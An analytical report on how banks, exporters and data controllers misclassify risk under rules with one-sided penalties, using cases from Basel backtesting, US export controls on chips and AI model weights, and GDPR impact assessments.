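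A market shock can cause breaches even at a bank that has reported its risks in good faith. Breaches at US banks reached their highest level since 2021 during the turmoil over US tariffs in spring 2025, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. To account for such shocks, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, after allowing for each bank's usual number of breaches. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. This increase is about twice the overall average number of breaches and is consistent with banks understating risk when capital is scarce.

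Comparing stated risk with later outcomes works well for loans because a bank's capital has little effect on whether a particular borrower defaults. It works less well for products. If a class IIa medical device never harms anyone, it may have been harmless all along, or the notified body may have made the manufacturer fix a dangerous fault. Many harms are also too rare for a few years of data to distinguish a product in the wrong class from a correctly classified one that caused harm by chance.

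### Clustering just below a threshold

When a numerical threshold separates two classes, researchers can look for an unusual number of cases just below it. Suppose the law requires an outside check for machines of 1,000 watts or more. If manufacturers sell ninety models rated at 990 to 999 watts and only ten rated at 1,000 to 1,009, the threshold is clearly affecting what they do. But they may have lawfully fitted slightly weaker motors, or they may have printed false ratings, and someone has to measure the machines to find out which. Chips designed to stay below export limits would form the same kind of cluster even if every specification were true.

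This method also misses the largest understatements. A manufacturer that rates a 1,500-watt machine at 700 watts is far from the cluster. Nor does the method work for the many classes that are defined in words instead of numbers. In the Hamburg case, the question was whether an app provided information for a diagnosis, so there was no numerical threshold for the app to fall just below.

Begley and colleagues used a threshold differently. Supervisors count a bank's breaches over the past year. A bank with four or fewer is in a green zone and faces no special scrutiny. A bank with five to nine is in a yellow zone, where it has to defend its model and usually needs more capital. A bank in the green zone therefore has good reason to be careful, while one that already expects to be in the yellow zone has less to lose from another breach.

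Banks with up to three breaches in the past three quarters averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. Bad models could produce the same gap, because a bank whose model has failed often will probably see it fail again. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared only banks with two to seven past breaches, whose models should be more alike. The averages still differed, at 0.50 and 2.48. This supports the idea that penalties affect how banks report risk, but the group with four or more breaches had only 24 quarterly observations, so a few bad quarters could have changed the result considerably.

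### Inspecting cases at random

The most direct way to find out how often companies misclassify is to choose products at random and have experts with full access to the facts reclassify them. If the experts look for mistakes in both directions, they can estimate the rates of over-classification and under-classification. Products that companies lawfully redesigned to qualify for a lower class don't distort the result, because the experts will agree with that class.

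Random inspection needs large samples if errors are rare. If companies under-classify 2% of products, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them. The experts may also disagree about the correct class, as the two Hamburg courts did. And they can't tell from a wrong class whether the company made a mistake or lied, unless they can also read its internal messages and question its staff.

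The European Central Bank came fairly close to this method in 2013, when it reviewed 25 German banks that were neither chosen at random nor limited to those under suspicion. Behn and colleagues report that the banks afterwards had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans, or 0.5% of their total corporate lending. The increases tended to be larger at banks where more loans were under the model-based rules, but the correlation was 0.33, which could be due to chance with only 25 banks.

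A case in New York showed how much the number of problems found can depend on who inspects. The State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's compliance reviews as inaccurate. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same group, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

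If the auditors were right, the city had missed most of the problems even at companies it was already looking at. The 32 companies may not be typical, so we can't use the figures to estimate how common violations are across New York. We also can't tell from the figures why the problems arose. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or publish an audit. Those employers have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover them.

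### Why enforcement records mostly show under-classification

Most of what the public learns about misclassification comes from fines and court cases, which are a poor guide to how often each kind of error happens. Suppose companies under-classify 50 products and over-classify 100. If an authority discovers one in ten of the under-classified products and never looks for over-classified ones, its records will contain five cases of under-classification and none of over-classification. Anyone who relies on those records will conclude that companies only under-classify, although over-classification is twice as common.

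The number of cases also depends on who complains. According to the same blog post, New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain, so the low number is weak evidence of how employers behave. If the city now inspects more employers, it will probably find more violations, even if employers are becoming more careful.

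Enforcement files are more useful as evidence of motive because investigators can often demand emails and test reports that outside researchers never see. A single message may establish whether a company knew its risk classification was wrong. But authorities tend to pursue cases they can prove, so a company that wrote down its plan is more likely to appear in the records than one whose managers never discussed the question in writing.

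Over-classification can go unrecorded even when the data are good. From 2002 to 2006, the banks in Begley and colleagues' study lost more than their stated amount only about a seventh as often as expected. Markets may have been unusually calm, or the banks may have overstated their risk to stay in the green zone. Supervisors penalized banks for having too many of these breaches, so a bank with too few had nothing to explain. The researchers note that the banks may have been cautious, but they were studying understatement and did not pursue that possibility.

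Authorities are more likely to notice excessive caution when it creates work for them, as the banks' defensive filing did for FinCEN. When a company buys a certificate it doesn't need, the cost falls on the company and perhaps its customers, who are unlikely to know the certificate was unnecessary.

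## Penalties that run in one direction: export-control classification

Under US export law, the authorities punish exporters for under-classifying products but not for over-classifying them. An exporter that treats a controlled product as uncontrolled risks fines, prison and a ban on exporting. One that applies for a licence it didn't need loses time and perhaps a customer. If companies weigh sanctions against delays and lost business, exporters should tend to over-classify, at least when they expect someone to check.

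### From the product to the licence

An exporter first works out which agency's rules apply. The State Department controls military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other items, including dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In BIS's *Commerce Control List (CCL) Order of Review Decision Tool*, a product that fits both sets of rules belongs under ITAR.

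For a product under the EAR, the exporter looks for a matching entry on the control list. BIS's *Classify your item* explains that each entry has a five-character code, with a digit for the category, a letter for the product group and three digits for the specific entry. A product that matches no entry is EAR99. The exporter then checks the destination, the customer and the use, because even an EAR99 product may need a licence if the customer is on a restricted list. Finally, it looks for a licence exception, which lets it ship a controlled product without a licence under certain conditions.

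Suppose an American company has written a program that encrypts files on office laptops, and wants to sell it to a bank in Brazil.

1. The company wrote the program for ordinary offices, so it falls under the EAR and not the military rules.
2. Encryption has its own entries in category 5 of the control list, and the letter for software is D. The program's entry is 5D002.
3. If the company also sells the program to the general public, the program may count as a mass-market product and move to a less restricted entry, 5D992.
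4. Brazil isn't under US sanctions. If the bank isn't on a restricted list either, the company can ship without a licence. If the program stays in 5D002, the company relies on an exception called ENC.

The company makes all these decisions itself. For some of the more sensitive encryption products, it must send BIS a classification request and wait 30 days before exporting under the exception, according to the 2019 text in LegalFix's *Section 740.17*. But it still has to decide whether its product belongs in that group.

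A company that self-classifies a program as 5D002 must also report it to the government. The report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 1 February. BIS wants each product listed only once, and a company with nothing new to report can say so in an email. Most mass-market products have been exempt since March 2021, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Reminder*, and products with an official classification are exempt too.

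The report is a weak check on under-classification, because a company that has wrongly labelled a controlled encryption product EAR99 doesn't file one. The mistake can also spread to resellers, because BIS's *Encryption FAQs* (2017) let them rely on a classification the manufacturer has shared with them, without filing their own report.

### What an official ruling settles

An official classification from BIS doesn't settle whether a product falls under ITAR. An exporter can ask the State Department to decide that question through a commodity jurisdiction determination. An exporter that asks the wrong agency may receive an answer that doesn't protect it.

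Torrey Pines exported thermal imaging systems, and customs officers seized two of them from carry-on luggage on a flight to Singapore. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the company had treated its products as dual-use, and a sister company had received a classification from BIS. The State Department decided that the systems were military items and upheld that decision when the company appealed.

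A ruling also depends on what the applicant tells the agency. FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal cameras, wanted a new heat sensor classified under BIS's rules instead of the stricter military ones. When officials worried that customers might use the sensor outside smartphones, FLIR replied that it had designed it specifically for smartphones. But FLIR had plans to sell the sensor for military use, according to European Sanctions' *BIS announces $300k settlement with FLIR Systems* (2021). The company paid $307,922 to settle the allegations. The conflict between its plans and what it told the government is stronger evidence of knowing misclassification than a wrong classification alone.

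### What a wrong class can cost

The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Penalties* also lists criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, which bars other businesses from taking part in export deals with it. The maximum civil fine normally rises with inflation, but the 2025 amount still applies because a government shutdown prevented officials from publishing the October 2025 price data (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

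The authorities can impose a civil fine without proving fault. Williams Mullen's *Company Incurs $6 Million Penalty for Export of Controlled Software* warns that they can bring a civil case even if they believe the company didn't know the rules, so a company can't avoid a civil fine by never checking its classification. Staying ignorant still has some advantage, because an internal memo proving the company knew its product needed a licence can turn a civil case into a criminal one.

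The fine also deters small violations more than large ones. Suppose an exporter makes a 40% profit on a sale for which BIS would have refused a licence. On a $10 million sale, the maximum civil fine is $20 million, so the expected fine exceeds the $4 million profit only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. On a $10,000 sale, the maximum is $374,474 and the profit is $4,000, so a chance of just over 1% is enough. These figures leave out prison and the loss of export privileges, which may deter a large company more than the fine does.

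### Three settlements

Keysight, a maker of electronic test equipment, exported software that simulates signals from several radar emitters at once, believing that it fell under BIS's rules. In November 2017 the State Department's export control office told the company that the military rules might apply and recommended that it ask for a ruling, according to Miller & Chevalier. The ruling put the software on the military list. By then Keysight had exported it to several countries, including China and Russia. It settled 24 alleged violations for $6.6 million, of which the government suspended $2.5 million. GW Thompson Law describes the error as apparently innocent. Keysight should perhaps have asked sooner, since the software simulates electronic warfare, but that would be carelessness rather than deliberate under-classification.

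The second settlement again involved FLIR, by then part of Teledyne, which exported camera parts that went into products made abroad. For most destinations, a foreign product containing controlled US parts usually falls under US rules only if those parts make up more than 25% of its value. JD Supra's *BIS Fines Thermal Camera Exporter $1 Million for China Export Violations* describes two errors in how the company valued its parts. It counted only the heat sensor in camera kits, and it left the lens out of the value of camera cores even when it shipped the two together.

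Suppose a foreign drone is worth $10,000. If the manufacturer counts only the $2,000 heat sensor in the camera kit, the US share appears to be 20% and the drone is outside the rules. If it counts the whole kit, worth $3,000, the share is 30% and it may need a US licence to sell the drone abroad. Teledyne FLIR's errors led it to conclude wrongly that some cameras weren't subject to the rules. It reported 19 alleged violations itself and paid $1 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). Both errors worked in the company's favour, which might look suspicious if it hadn't come forward. But disclosure doesn't prove that the original mistake was honest, because it can lower the penalty.

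Applied Materials, which makes machines for producing chips, paid far more. It sent equipment from the United States to South Korea and then to a Chinese company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need special licences to receive US goods. It reasoned that the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$252 million penalty highlights consequences of misunderstanding regulations* reports BIS's answer that this test comes from customs law and isn't in the EAR. The company had chosen the wrong test before it reached the control list. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions, which Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls uncommon.

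The Applied Materials case is the hardest to interpret. A company of that size can afford export lawyers, and the mistaken test made about $126 million in sales possible. Yet according to the settlement, the strategy came from a wrong conclusion about the law. A company can sincerely believe a legal argument and still examine it less carefully because it is profitable.

### Chips just below the limits

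Some companies redesign a product to avoid a stricter classification instead of misclassifying it. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using limits on both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then lawfully sold a modified version of its A100 chip in China, the A800, which exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the restrictions.

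A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the limits with new ones based on total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is a score that combines the speed of a chip's calculations with the length of the numbers it handles, and performance density is that score divided by the chip's area. Entry 3A090 has two levels, and a chip belongs to a level if it meets the criteria in either of that level's rows.

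| Level of 3A090 | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density limits make it harder to avoid the rules by dividing a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a performance of 4,800 and a density of 6. Its maker could divide it into three chips with a performance of 1,600 each, but each would still have a density of 6 and remain in the higher level.

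Companies could still redesign their chips to avoid the controls, since a chip with a performance of 2,300 and a density of 3.0 meets none of the four rows. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had similar figures, but in April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. A lawful redesign can therefore avoid the licence requirement only temporarily, which makes redesigning less attractive to companies that need years to develop a product.

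The rules have also changed who must prove a chip's class. In January 2025, BIS added checks for factories that make or package advanced chips. These factories must presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved or authorised status belongs in 3A090.a, unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption. Some chips will probably end up in the higher class because nobody can prove in time that they are below the limits. The government has accepted some over-classification to catch designers who misstate what their chips can do.

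The higher class is also less of a burden when BIS is willing to grant licences. In January 2026, BIS set conditions for licensing some advanced chips to China. Under one condition, a company can ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships to US customers for use in the United States. A chipmaker that can get such a licence has less reason to design a weaker chip.

### The withdrawn control on AI model weights

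BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) also added some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to the control list. The new entry, 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. BIS judged training compute a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, but said it would consider better measures if they became available.

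A developer could classify its own model or ask BIS for guidance. It would have added up the operations used in training, including later fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and preparing the data. Two exclusions complicated the count:

- A developer could take a published model and train it further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or, if higher, a quarter of a benchmark amount. That amount was the compute needed to match the most capable published model.
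- A model was also outside the entry if its training took less compute than that benchmark amount. At the time, BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this exclusion would have mattered only as published models became larger.

The main test left little room for honest error, because a developer can count its own training operations. Outsiders would have had more trouble counting them, since the developer holds most of the necessary records. Estimates of the benchmark amount would have been less precise, because they required comparing models across several widely used tests. A developer could also have lawfully stayed outside the entry by stopping training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, even if better methods made its model as capable as one above the limit.

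How much the higher class would have restricted a developer depended on where it kept its weights. BIS would normally have refused licences to export weights to most countries, but it planned to approve them for 18 allied destinations and exempted many transfers there from the licence requirement. It placed no new restrictions on people abroad using a model over the internet. A developer that ran its models from American data centres could therefore have accepted the higher class with little disruption, while one that wanted to store weights in, say, the Gulf would probably have been refused a licence.

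No developer had to make this choice under threat of a fine. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) confirmed that the rule was still legally in effect, and BIS did not remove the entry for model weights until November 2026. For eighteen months, companies had to decide for themselves how much attention to give a rule that existed on paper, as Pillsbury observed. A developer that kept treating its weights as controlled would have been acting cautiously with no immediate prospect of punishment for doing otherwise, although a later administration might have changed the enforcement policy.

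### Where excessive caution would show up

Evidence of over-classification has to come from outside the settlements. Licence applications are one possible source. BIS returns an application without action if the exporter didn't need a licence, but it also does so for other reasons, such as missing information. A count of returned applications would therefore overstate the problem unless it excluded those returned for other reasons. It would also miss exporters who wrongly assumed they needed a licence and gave up the sale.

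Universities face this problem in their own laboratories. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. An exemption covers much research that scientists intend to publish, but a cautious administrator may not trust it. If a university keeps a foreign doctoral student away from an instrument whose technology isn't controlled, it has over-classified the technology. The student may never find out, and the university has no reason to record the decision as a mistake. The number of restricted projects alone wouldn't measure over-classification, because some of them may involve technology that really is controlled.

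Foreign buyers may also avoid American parts because US rules can apply to the finished product that contains them. From the 2000s, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites that customers could launch on Chinese rockets because they contained no parts controlled under ITAR. This is evidence that American suppliers can lose sales because of the higher class, but not that they choose too high a class. A supplier that fears losing such buyers has a reason to choose one that is too low.

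Exporters seem to be asking for more help. BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* records 35,516 phone and email inquiries to its exporter services office, about 15% more than the year before. Some of those exporters were probably worried about penalties, while others may have found new rules confusing. A company that asks may also end up with a more accurate classification instead of a higher one.

### Do one-sided penalties make exporters cautious?

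BIS sometimes imposes large penalties for modest sales. Between 2021 and 2024, a California manufacturer sold about $400,000 worth of brushes, through distributors, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List without the required licences. The settlement included a suspended penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the sales, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). The violation concerned the customers rather than the classification of the brushes, but the same maximum fines apply to misclassification.

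Such penalties can deter only companies that know they may be breaking the rules. According to Williams Mullen, companies without export compliance resources all too often overlook the requirements. A higher maximum fine would do little to make these companies more careful.

Teledyne FLIR, by contrast, had good reason to expect further attention from BIS, which had already penalised FLIR in 2021, and the company later reported its own violations. This fits the idea that one-sided penalties work mainly on exporters who expect a check. One case can't establish that, though, particularly since a large company can also afford staff to find such errors.

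Peters, a senior US export enforcement official, has called the current maximum fines insufficient, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that fines are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, and that pending bills could raise fines further. Companies with export lawyers will probably notice the higher fines and may begin to apply for licences they don't need. Training or a call from an official would probably help a company that doesn't know the rules more than a higher maximum fine would.

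## A cheap step and a costly step: data protection impact assessments

An exporter classifies a product once, but under the GDPR an organisation that plans to use personal data may have to classify the same project twice. It first decides whether the project is likely to put people at high risk, in which case it has to write a data protection impact assessment. It later decides whether the risk is still high after it has added safeguards. If so, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

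Article 35 governs the first decision. The written assessment must cover the risks and explain why the planned use of data is necessary and proportionate. The organisation keeps it on file and doesn't need anyone's approval. Some projects always need an assessment, such as those that use health records on a large scale or systematically monitor large public places.

Article 36 governs the second decision. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more if the plan is complicated (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020, *The requests for prior consultation*). It can also use its other powers, including banning the project.

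Under *Article 36 Prior consultation* (2016), an organisation must consult if the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, this wording would cover nearly every project with an assessment, because most are risky without safeguards. Regulators read it more narrowly. The Polish authority told Osiej and Czarnecki that an organisation must consult only if it can't reduce the risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and its cost. This reading spares authorities many requests, but it also lets each organisation judge whether its own safeguards are good enough.

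Skipping a required assessment carries the same maximum fine as skipping a required consultation, €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the costs of complying are very different. Suppose a company expects a 5% chance that an authority will discover a missing assessment or consultation, and that discovery would cost it €500,000. The expected sanction is €25,000 in either case. If an assessment takes €5,000 of staff time, it is financially worth writing once the company sees a 20% chance that the law requires it. If a consultation delays a project worth €1,000 a day by 77 days, it costs €77,000, so the company expects to save money by not consulting, even when it is certain that it should.

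Organisations are therefore likely to overstate risk at the first step, where an assessment is cheap and gives them something to show an inspector, and understate it at the second, where consultation brings delay and scrutiny.

### Which projects need an assessment

In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities published nine criteria for recognising high-risk projects:

1. The project scores or profiles people.
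2. Software makes decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.
3. The organisation monitors people systematically.
4. The data are sensitive or very personal.
5. The project uses data on a large scale.
6. It combines sets of data in ways people wouldn't expect.
7. It involves vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees.
8. It uses new technology, or existing technology in a new way.
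9. It can prevent people from exercising a right or obtaining a service or contract.

A project that meets two of these criteria usually needs an assessment, and sometimes one is enough. If an organisation decides against an assessment for a project that meets two, it should record its reasons. The authorities also recommend writing an assessment when it's unclear whether the law requires one, so an organisation that writes an unnecessary assessment may be following official advice rather than acting defensively.

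Each national authority must also publish a list of the kinds of processing that need an assessment, and may publish a second list of those that don't. (Processing is the GDPR's word for almost anything an organisation does with personal data.) France's list of exemptions, for instance, covers ordinary systems that control building entry and record working hours, but not biometric ones, which recognise people by their faces or other physical features.

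### Facial recognition at a workplace entrance

Suppose a company with 300 employees wants to replace its entry badges with a camera that recognises faces, because employees have been lending each other their badges. The system would store a numerical template of each face and record when each person arrives.

The first decision is easy. The company should write an assessment because the project meets at least three of the nine criteria. Data that identify people by their faces are sensitive under the GDPR, employees count as vulnerable because they can't easily refuse their employer, and the technology is fairly new. The arrival records may also amount to systematic monitoring, which would be a fourth.

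In the assessment, the company finds that a thief could steal the whole database, and employees can't replace their faces as they would a password. The system may also fail to recognise some employees, and managers may use the arrival records to discipline people. The company could store each template only on a card the employee carries, offer an ordinary badge to anyone who prefers one, and keep the arrival records away from managers. It could then reasonably conclude that the remaining risk isn't high and go ahead without consulting the regulator.

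Now suppose the company keeps the templates in a central database because cards are inconvenient. It encrypts the database and offers a badge only to employees who ask their manager. It is debatable whether the remaining risk is high, and the person completing the assessment knows that a "high" rating will delay the project by months. If that person changes the likelihood of a theft from "possible" to "remote", the overall rating may fall to "medium". Someone who reads the file later will find it hard to tell whether the company reduced the risk or only changed the rating.

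The assessment should also cover whether the company needs facial recognition at all. In February 2024 the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The ICO found that Serco Leisure hadn't shown why it couldn't use less intrusive means such as ID cards.

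### How often organisations consult

Osiej and Czarnecki asked European authorities how many requests for consultation they had received since the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The table combines the replies with the number of fines they report and approximate populations in 2020.

| Country | Requests by October 2020 | Requests per million people | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 16 | 5 |
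| Iceland | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Croatia | 35 | 9 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | 3 | Not given |
| Latvia | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Germany | 1 | 0.01 | 26 |
| Poland | No valid request | 0 | 9 |

Even Finland's 90 requests are few for more than two years. Osiej and Czarnecki suggest that fear of fines may deter organisations from making requests, since Germany and Poland had imposed more fines than Finland and received far fewer requests. But they say they have too little data to establish a cause, and the pattern disappears when the fines are adjusted for population, because Finland had imposed about three times as many per head as Germany. Small countries may consult more per head partly because every country, even a small one, has a tax office and a police force.

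The counts may not be comparable either. The Polish authority received several letters titled "request for prior consultation" that were ordinary legal questions, and another authority might have counted them. The German figure may also be incomplete, because Germany has a separate authority in each state.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, received 16 consultation requests in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. It had received 30 by October 2020, or about 13 a year, so the rate has hardly changed. If organisations had failed to consult mainly because the law was new to them, the number should have grown as they learned about it.

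IMY took an average of 102 days to deal with a request in 2024 and 77 days in 2025. The 2024 average is longer than the legal limit of 14 weeks (98 days), but IMY reports that it met the deadline every time. This is possible because the time an authority spends waiting for information it has requested doesn't count towards the limit.

Swedish organisations don't generally avoid contacting their data protection authority, IMY. In 2023 they reported 5,961 data breaches to it and sent it 16 requests for consultation. But a breach has already happened, and customers or journalists may find out about it anyway. The duty to report a breach also applies at a lower level of risk than the duty to consult, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

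### Why they stay away

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 staff members of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. According to its report *GDPR in practice* (2024), the authorities received very few requests for consultation. Interviewees mostly said this was because organisations didn't fully understand the risks of what they were doing or how to prevent them.

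Some public bodies avoided the data protection authority for a different reason. One interviewee described a public body that developed a project without contacting the authority because it feared a "no". Another remarked that public authorities "rather develop and deal with consequences later". In some member states the authority can't fine public bodies, so fear of a fine can't explain why they stay away there. They may not want anyone to stop the project.

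Consultation may also offer less protection than it seems to. The GDPR provides for written advice, and an authority that doesn't reply in time can still intervene later. Osiej and Czarnecki nevertheless argue that consultation removes the risk of a later penalty, because the organisation receives a binding opinion. Authority staff told FRA that they keep their advice general so that they don't have to judge their own guidance if someone later complains. Some also said they couldn't assess certain risks without a site visit, which they can make only after the project has started. An organisation could therefore wait three months and still not know whether its plan is lawful.

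Consulting the data protection authority went better in one Dutch case. In 2021, an assessment of Google's office software for schools and universities found high risks that Google hadn't removed. Dutch education organisations took the matter to the authority, which advised schools to stop using the software if Google didn't solve the problems before the new school year. Google agreed to changes that summer. Because another company had designed the software, the high rating gave the schools leverage that an organisation assessing its own product doesn't have.

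### Do organisations write too many assessments?

The evidence for the first half of the hypothesis is weaker. La villa numeris' *GDPR* (2026), a position paper from a French think tank, describes a tendency to write assessments for processing that doesn't need them. The paper argues for simpler rules, which gives the think tank a reason to emphasise unnecessary work. The officials FRA interviewed described the opposite problem, a low number of assessments.

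Both accounts can be true. A bank with a legal department may assess every new customer form, while a small retailer installs cameras without having heard of Article 35. Officials also see only some assessments, mainly those they demand during an investigation or receive with a request for consultation, so they would rarely come across an unnecessary one for a harmless customer form.

Interviewees said that larger fines had made companies take data protection seriously. One recalled that the authority used to talk to junior IT staff and now meets directors and lawyers. We would expect this if companies assess defensively, but directors may also be paying attention because their companies actually use data in risky ways.

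Elsewhere the threat of a fine looks weak. IMY opened 326 investigations in 2025, and all but 14 began with a complaint. It imposed three fines, the largest 100,000 kronor (roughly €9,000), and none was for a missing assessment or consultation. As with New York's hiring tools, people rarely complain about processing they don't know about, so an organisation that quietly skips both steps has little to fear. If the chance of discovery is low enough, even an assessment that takes little work isn't worth writing, and the organisation tends to understate its risk at both steps.

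Iwaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 45 studies of privacy impact assessments in practice and found little evidence of how widely organisations use them or how well they work. Published assessments are a poor sample, because the GDPR doesn't require publication and organisations are unlikely to publish assessments that embarrass them.

### Missing and inadequate assessments

Authorities sometimes punish failures at the first step. In 2020 Finland's authority fined a water company, Kymen Vesi, €16,000 for tracking its employees' vehicles without an impact assessment. In 2021 Spain's authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €3.15 million, before a discount for early payment, over facial recognition in its shops. Only €50,000 of that was for an inadequate impact assessment, and most of the rest was for using the data unlawfully.

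A Swedish school failed at both steps when it used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for a few weeks. In 2019 the Swedish authority fined the school board 200,000 kronor because it had used the pupils' data unlawfully, hadn't written an adequate assessment and hadn't consulted the authority. Without a proper assessment, the school had no record showing that it needed to consult.

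An organisation can also choose the higher class and then underestimate the risk. South Wales Police wrote an impact assessment for its use of live facial recognition, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, which violated the right to private life. The force had assumed in its assessment that there was no such violation, so it had neither properly assessed the risks nor planned measures against them. Separate rules for law enforcement applied, which similarly require an assessment. A lower court had accepted the same assessment in 2019, so the force's mistake wasn't obvious.

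Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, Snapchat, in 2023. That October the ICO issued a preliminary notice, which provisionally found that Snap's assessment before the launch hadn't adequately covered the risks, particularly to children. Snap carried out a more thorough review, and in May 2024 the ICO closed its inquiry without finding a breach. Snap therefore shouldn't be counted as a company that under-classified its risk, because it had written an assessment before the launch and the dispute was over how good that assessment was.

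### Perhaps the safeguards work

A more favourable explanation for the low number of consultations is that an organisation finding a high risk can add safeguards until the risk is acceptable, as the employer in the example did by storing templates on cards. This is usually faster than waiting for the authority. The Polish authority describes the need to consult as exceptional, so a small number may be what legislators intended. The prospect of a long delay may also persuade organisations to choose better safeguards.

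Better safeguards can't easily explain the differences between countries. Finland had more than a thousand times as many requests per head as Germany, and German safeguards are surely not that much better. Some of the gap may exist only because authorities count requests differently. The steady Swedish numbers could mean that organisations became better at reducing risk as they took on riskier projects, or that they kept avoiding the authority.

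The most useful missing figures are how many assessments organisations write, how many projects they rate as high-risk before safeguards, and how many they still rate as high-risk afterwards. Suppose Swedish organisations rated 2,000 projects as high-risk before safeguards in 2025. The 13 consultations would mean they reported a remaining high risk in fewer than one project in 150. The safeguards may have worked very well, or organisations may have avoided reporting many of the risks that remained, so researchers would also need to examine the projects themselves.

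Random inspections could settle this if experts rated the projects without seeing the owner's rating and checked whether the safeguards were in place. If the experts found a high remaining risk in many projects where the owner had not, organisations would be under-classifying at the second step.

To find out whether they did so strategically, researchers could compare similar projects at companies with a fixed launch date, which lose more by waiting, and at companies that can start at any time. If companies with fixed dates report a lower remaining risk for the same system and safeguards, the delay from consulting is probably influencing their ratings. Drafts of the assessments would also help, particularly if they show that someone lowered a rating from "high" to "medium" without adding a safeguard.

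The same kind of inspection could test the first step, provided that it included projects without assessments as well as projects with them.

### The planned EU-wide lists

The European Commission wants to replace the national lists with two lists for the whole EU, one of processing that needs an assessment and one of processing that doesn't. Each country can now choose whether to have the second list, but the proposal would make it compulsory. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission presented in November 2025.

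The main disagreement about the lists is over who should write them. The Commission proposed that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, should prepare them and the Commission should adopt them. According to the legal news site Lexgo, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor welcomed common lists but wanted the board to have the final say. A draft negotiating position from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would give the board that say. The board would publish the lists itself within nine months of the new rules taking effect and review them at least every three years. National lists would remain valid until the board publishes the common ones.

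The member states' governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The package was still pending on 19 November, when a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, companies and others urged legislators not to weaken data protection. Their statement, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (LDH, 2026), also warns that the changes would make the law more complex and less certain. For now, organisations must use the national lists.

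Common lists would make the first decision easier. A company could confidently skip an assessment if its project were on the list of exemptions, and would have less excuse for skipping one if its project were on the list of those that require one. The June draft also gives organisations a small new reason to rate their risk as low. It would excuse some businesses with simple customer relationships, such as craftsmen, from giving customers certain information about how their data is used, but only if the processing is unlikely to be high-risk under Article 35. A business that rates its processing as high-risk would have to write an assessment and would also lose this exemption.

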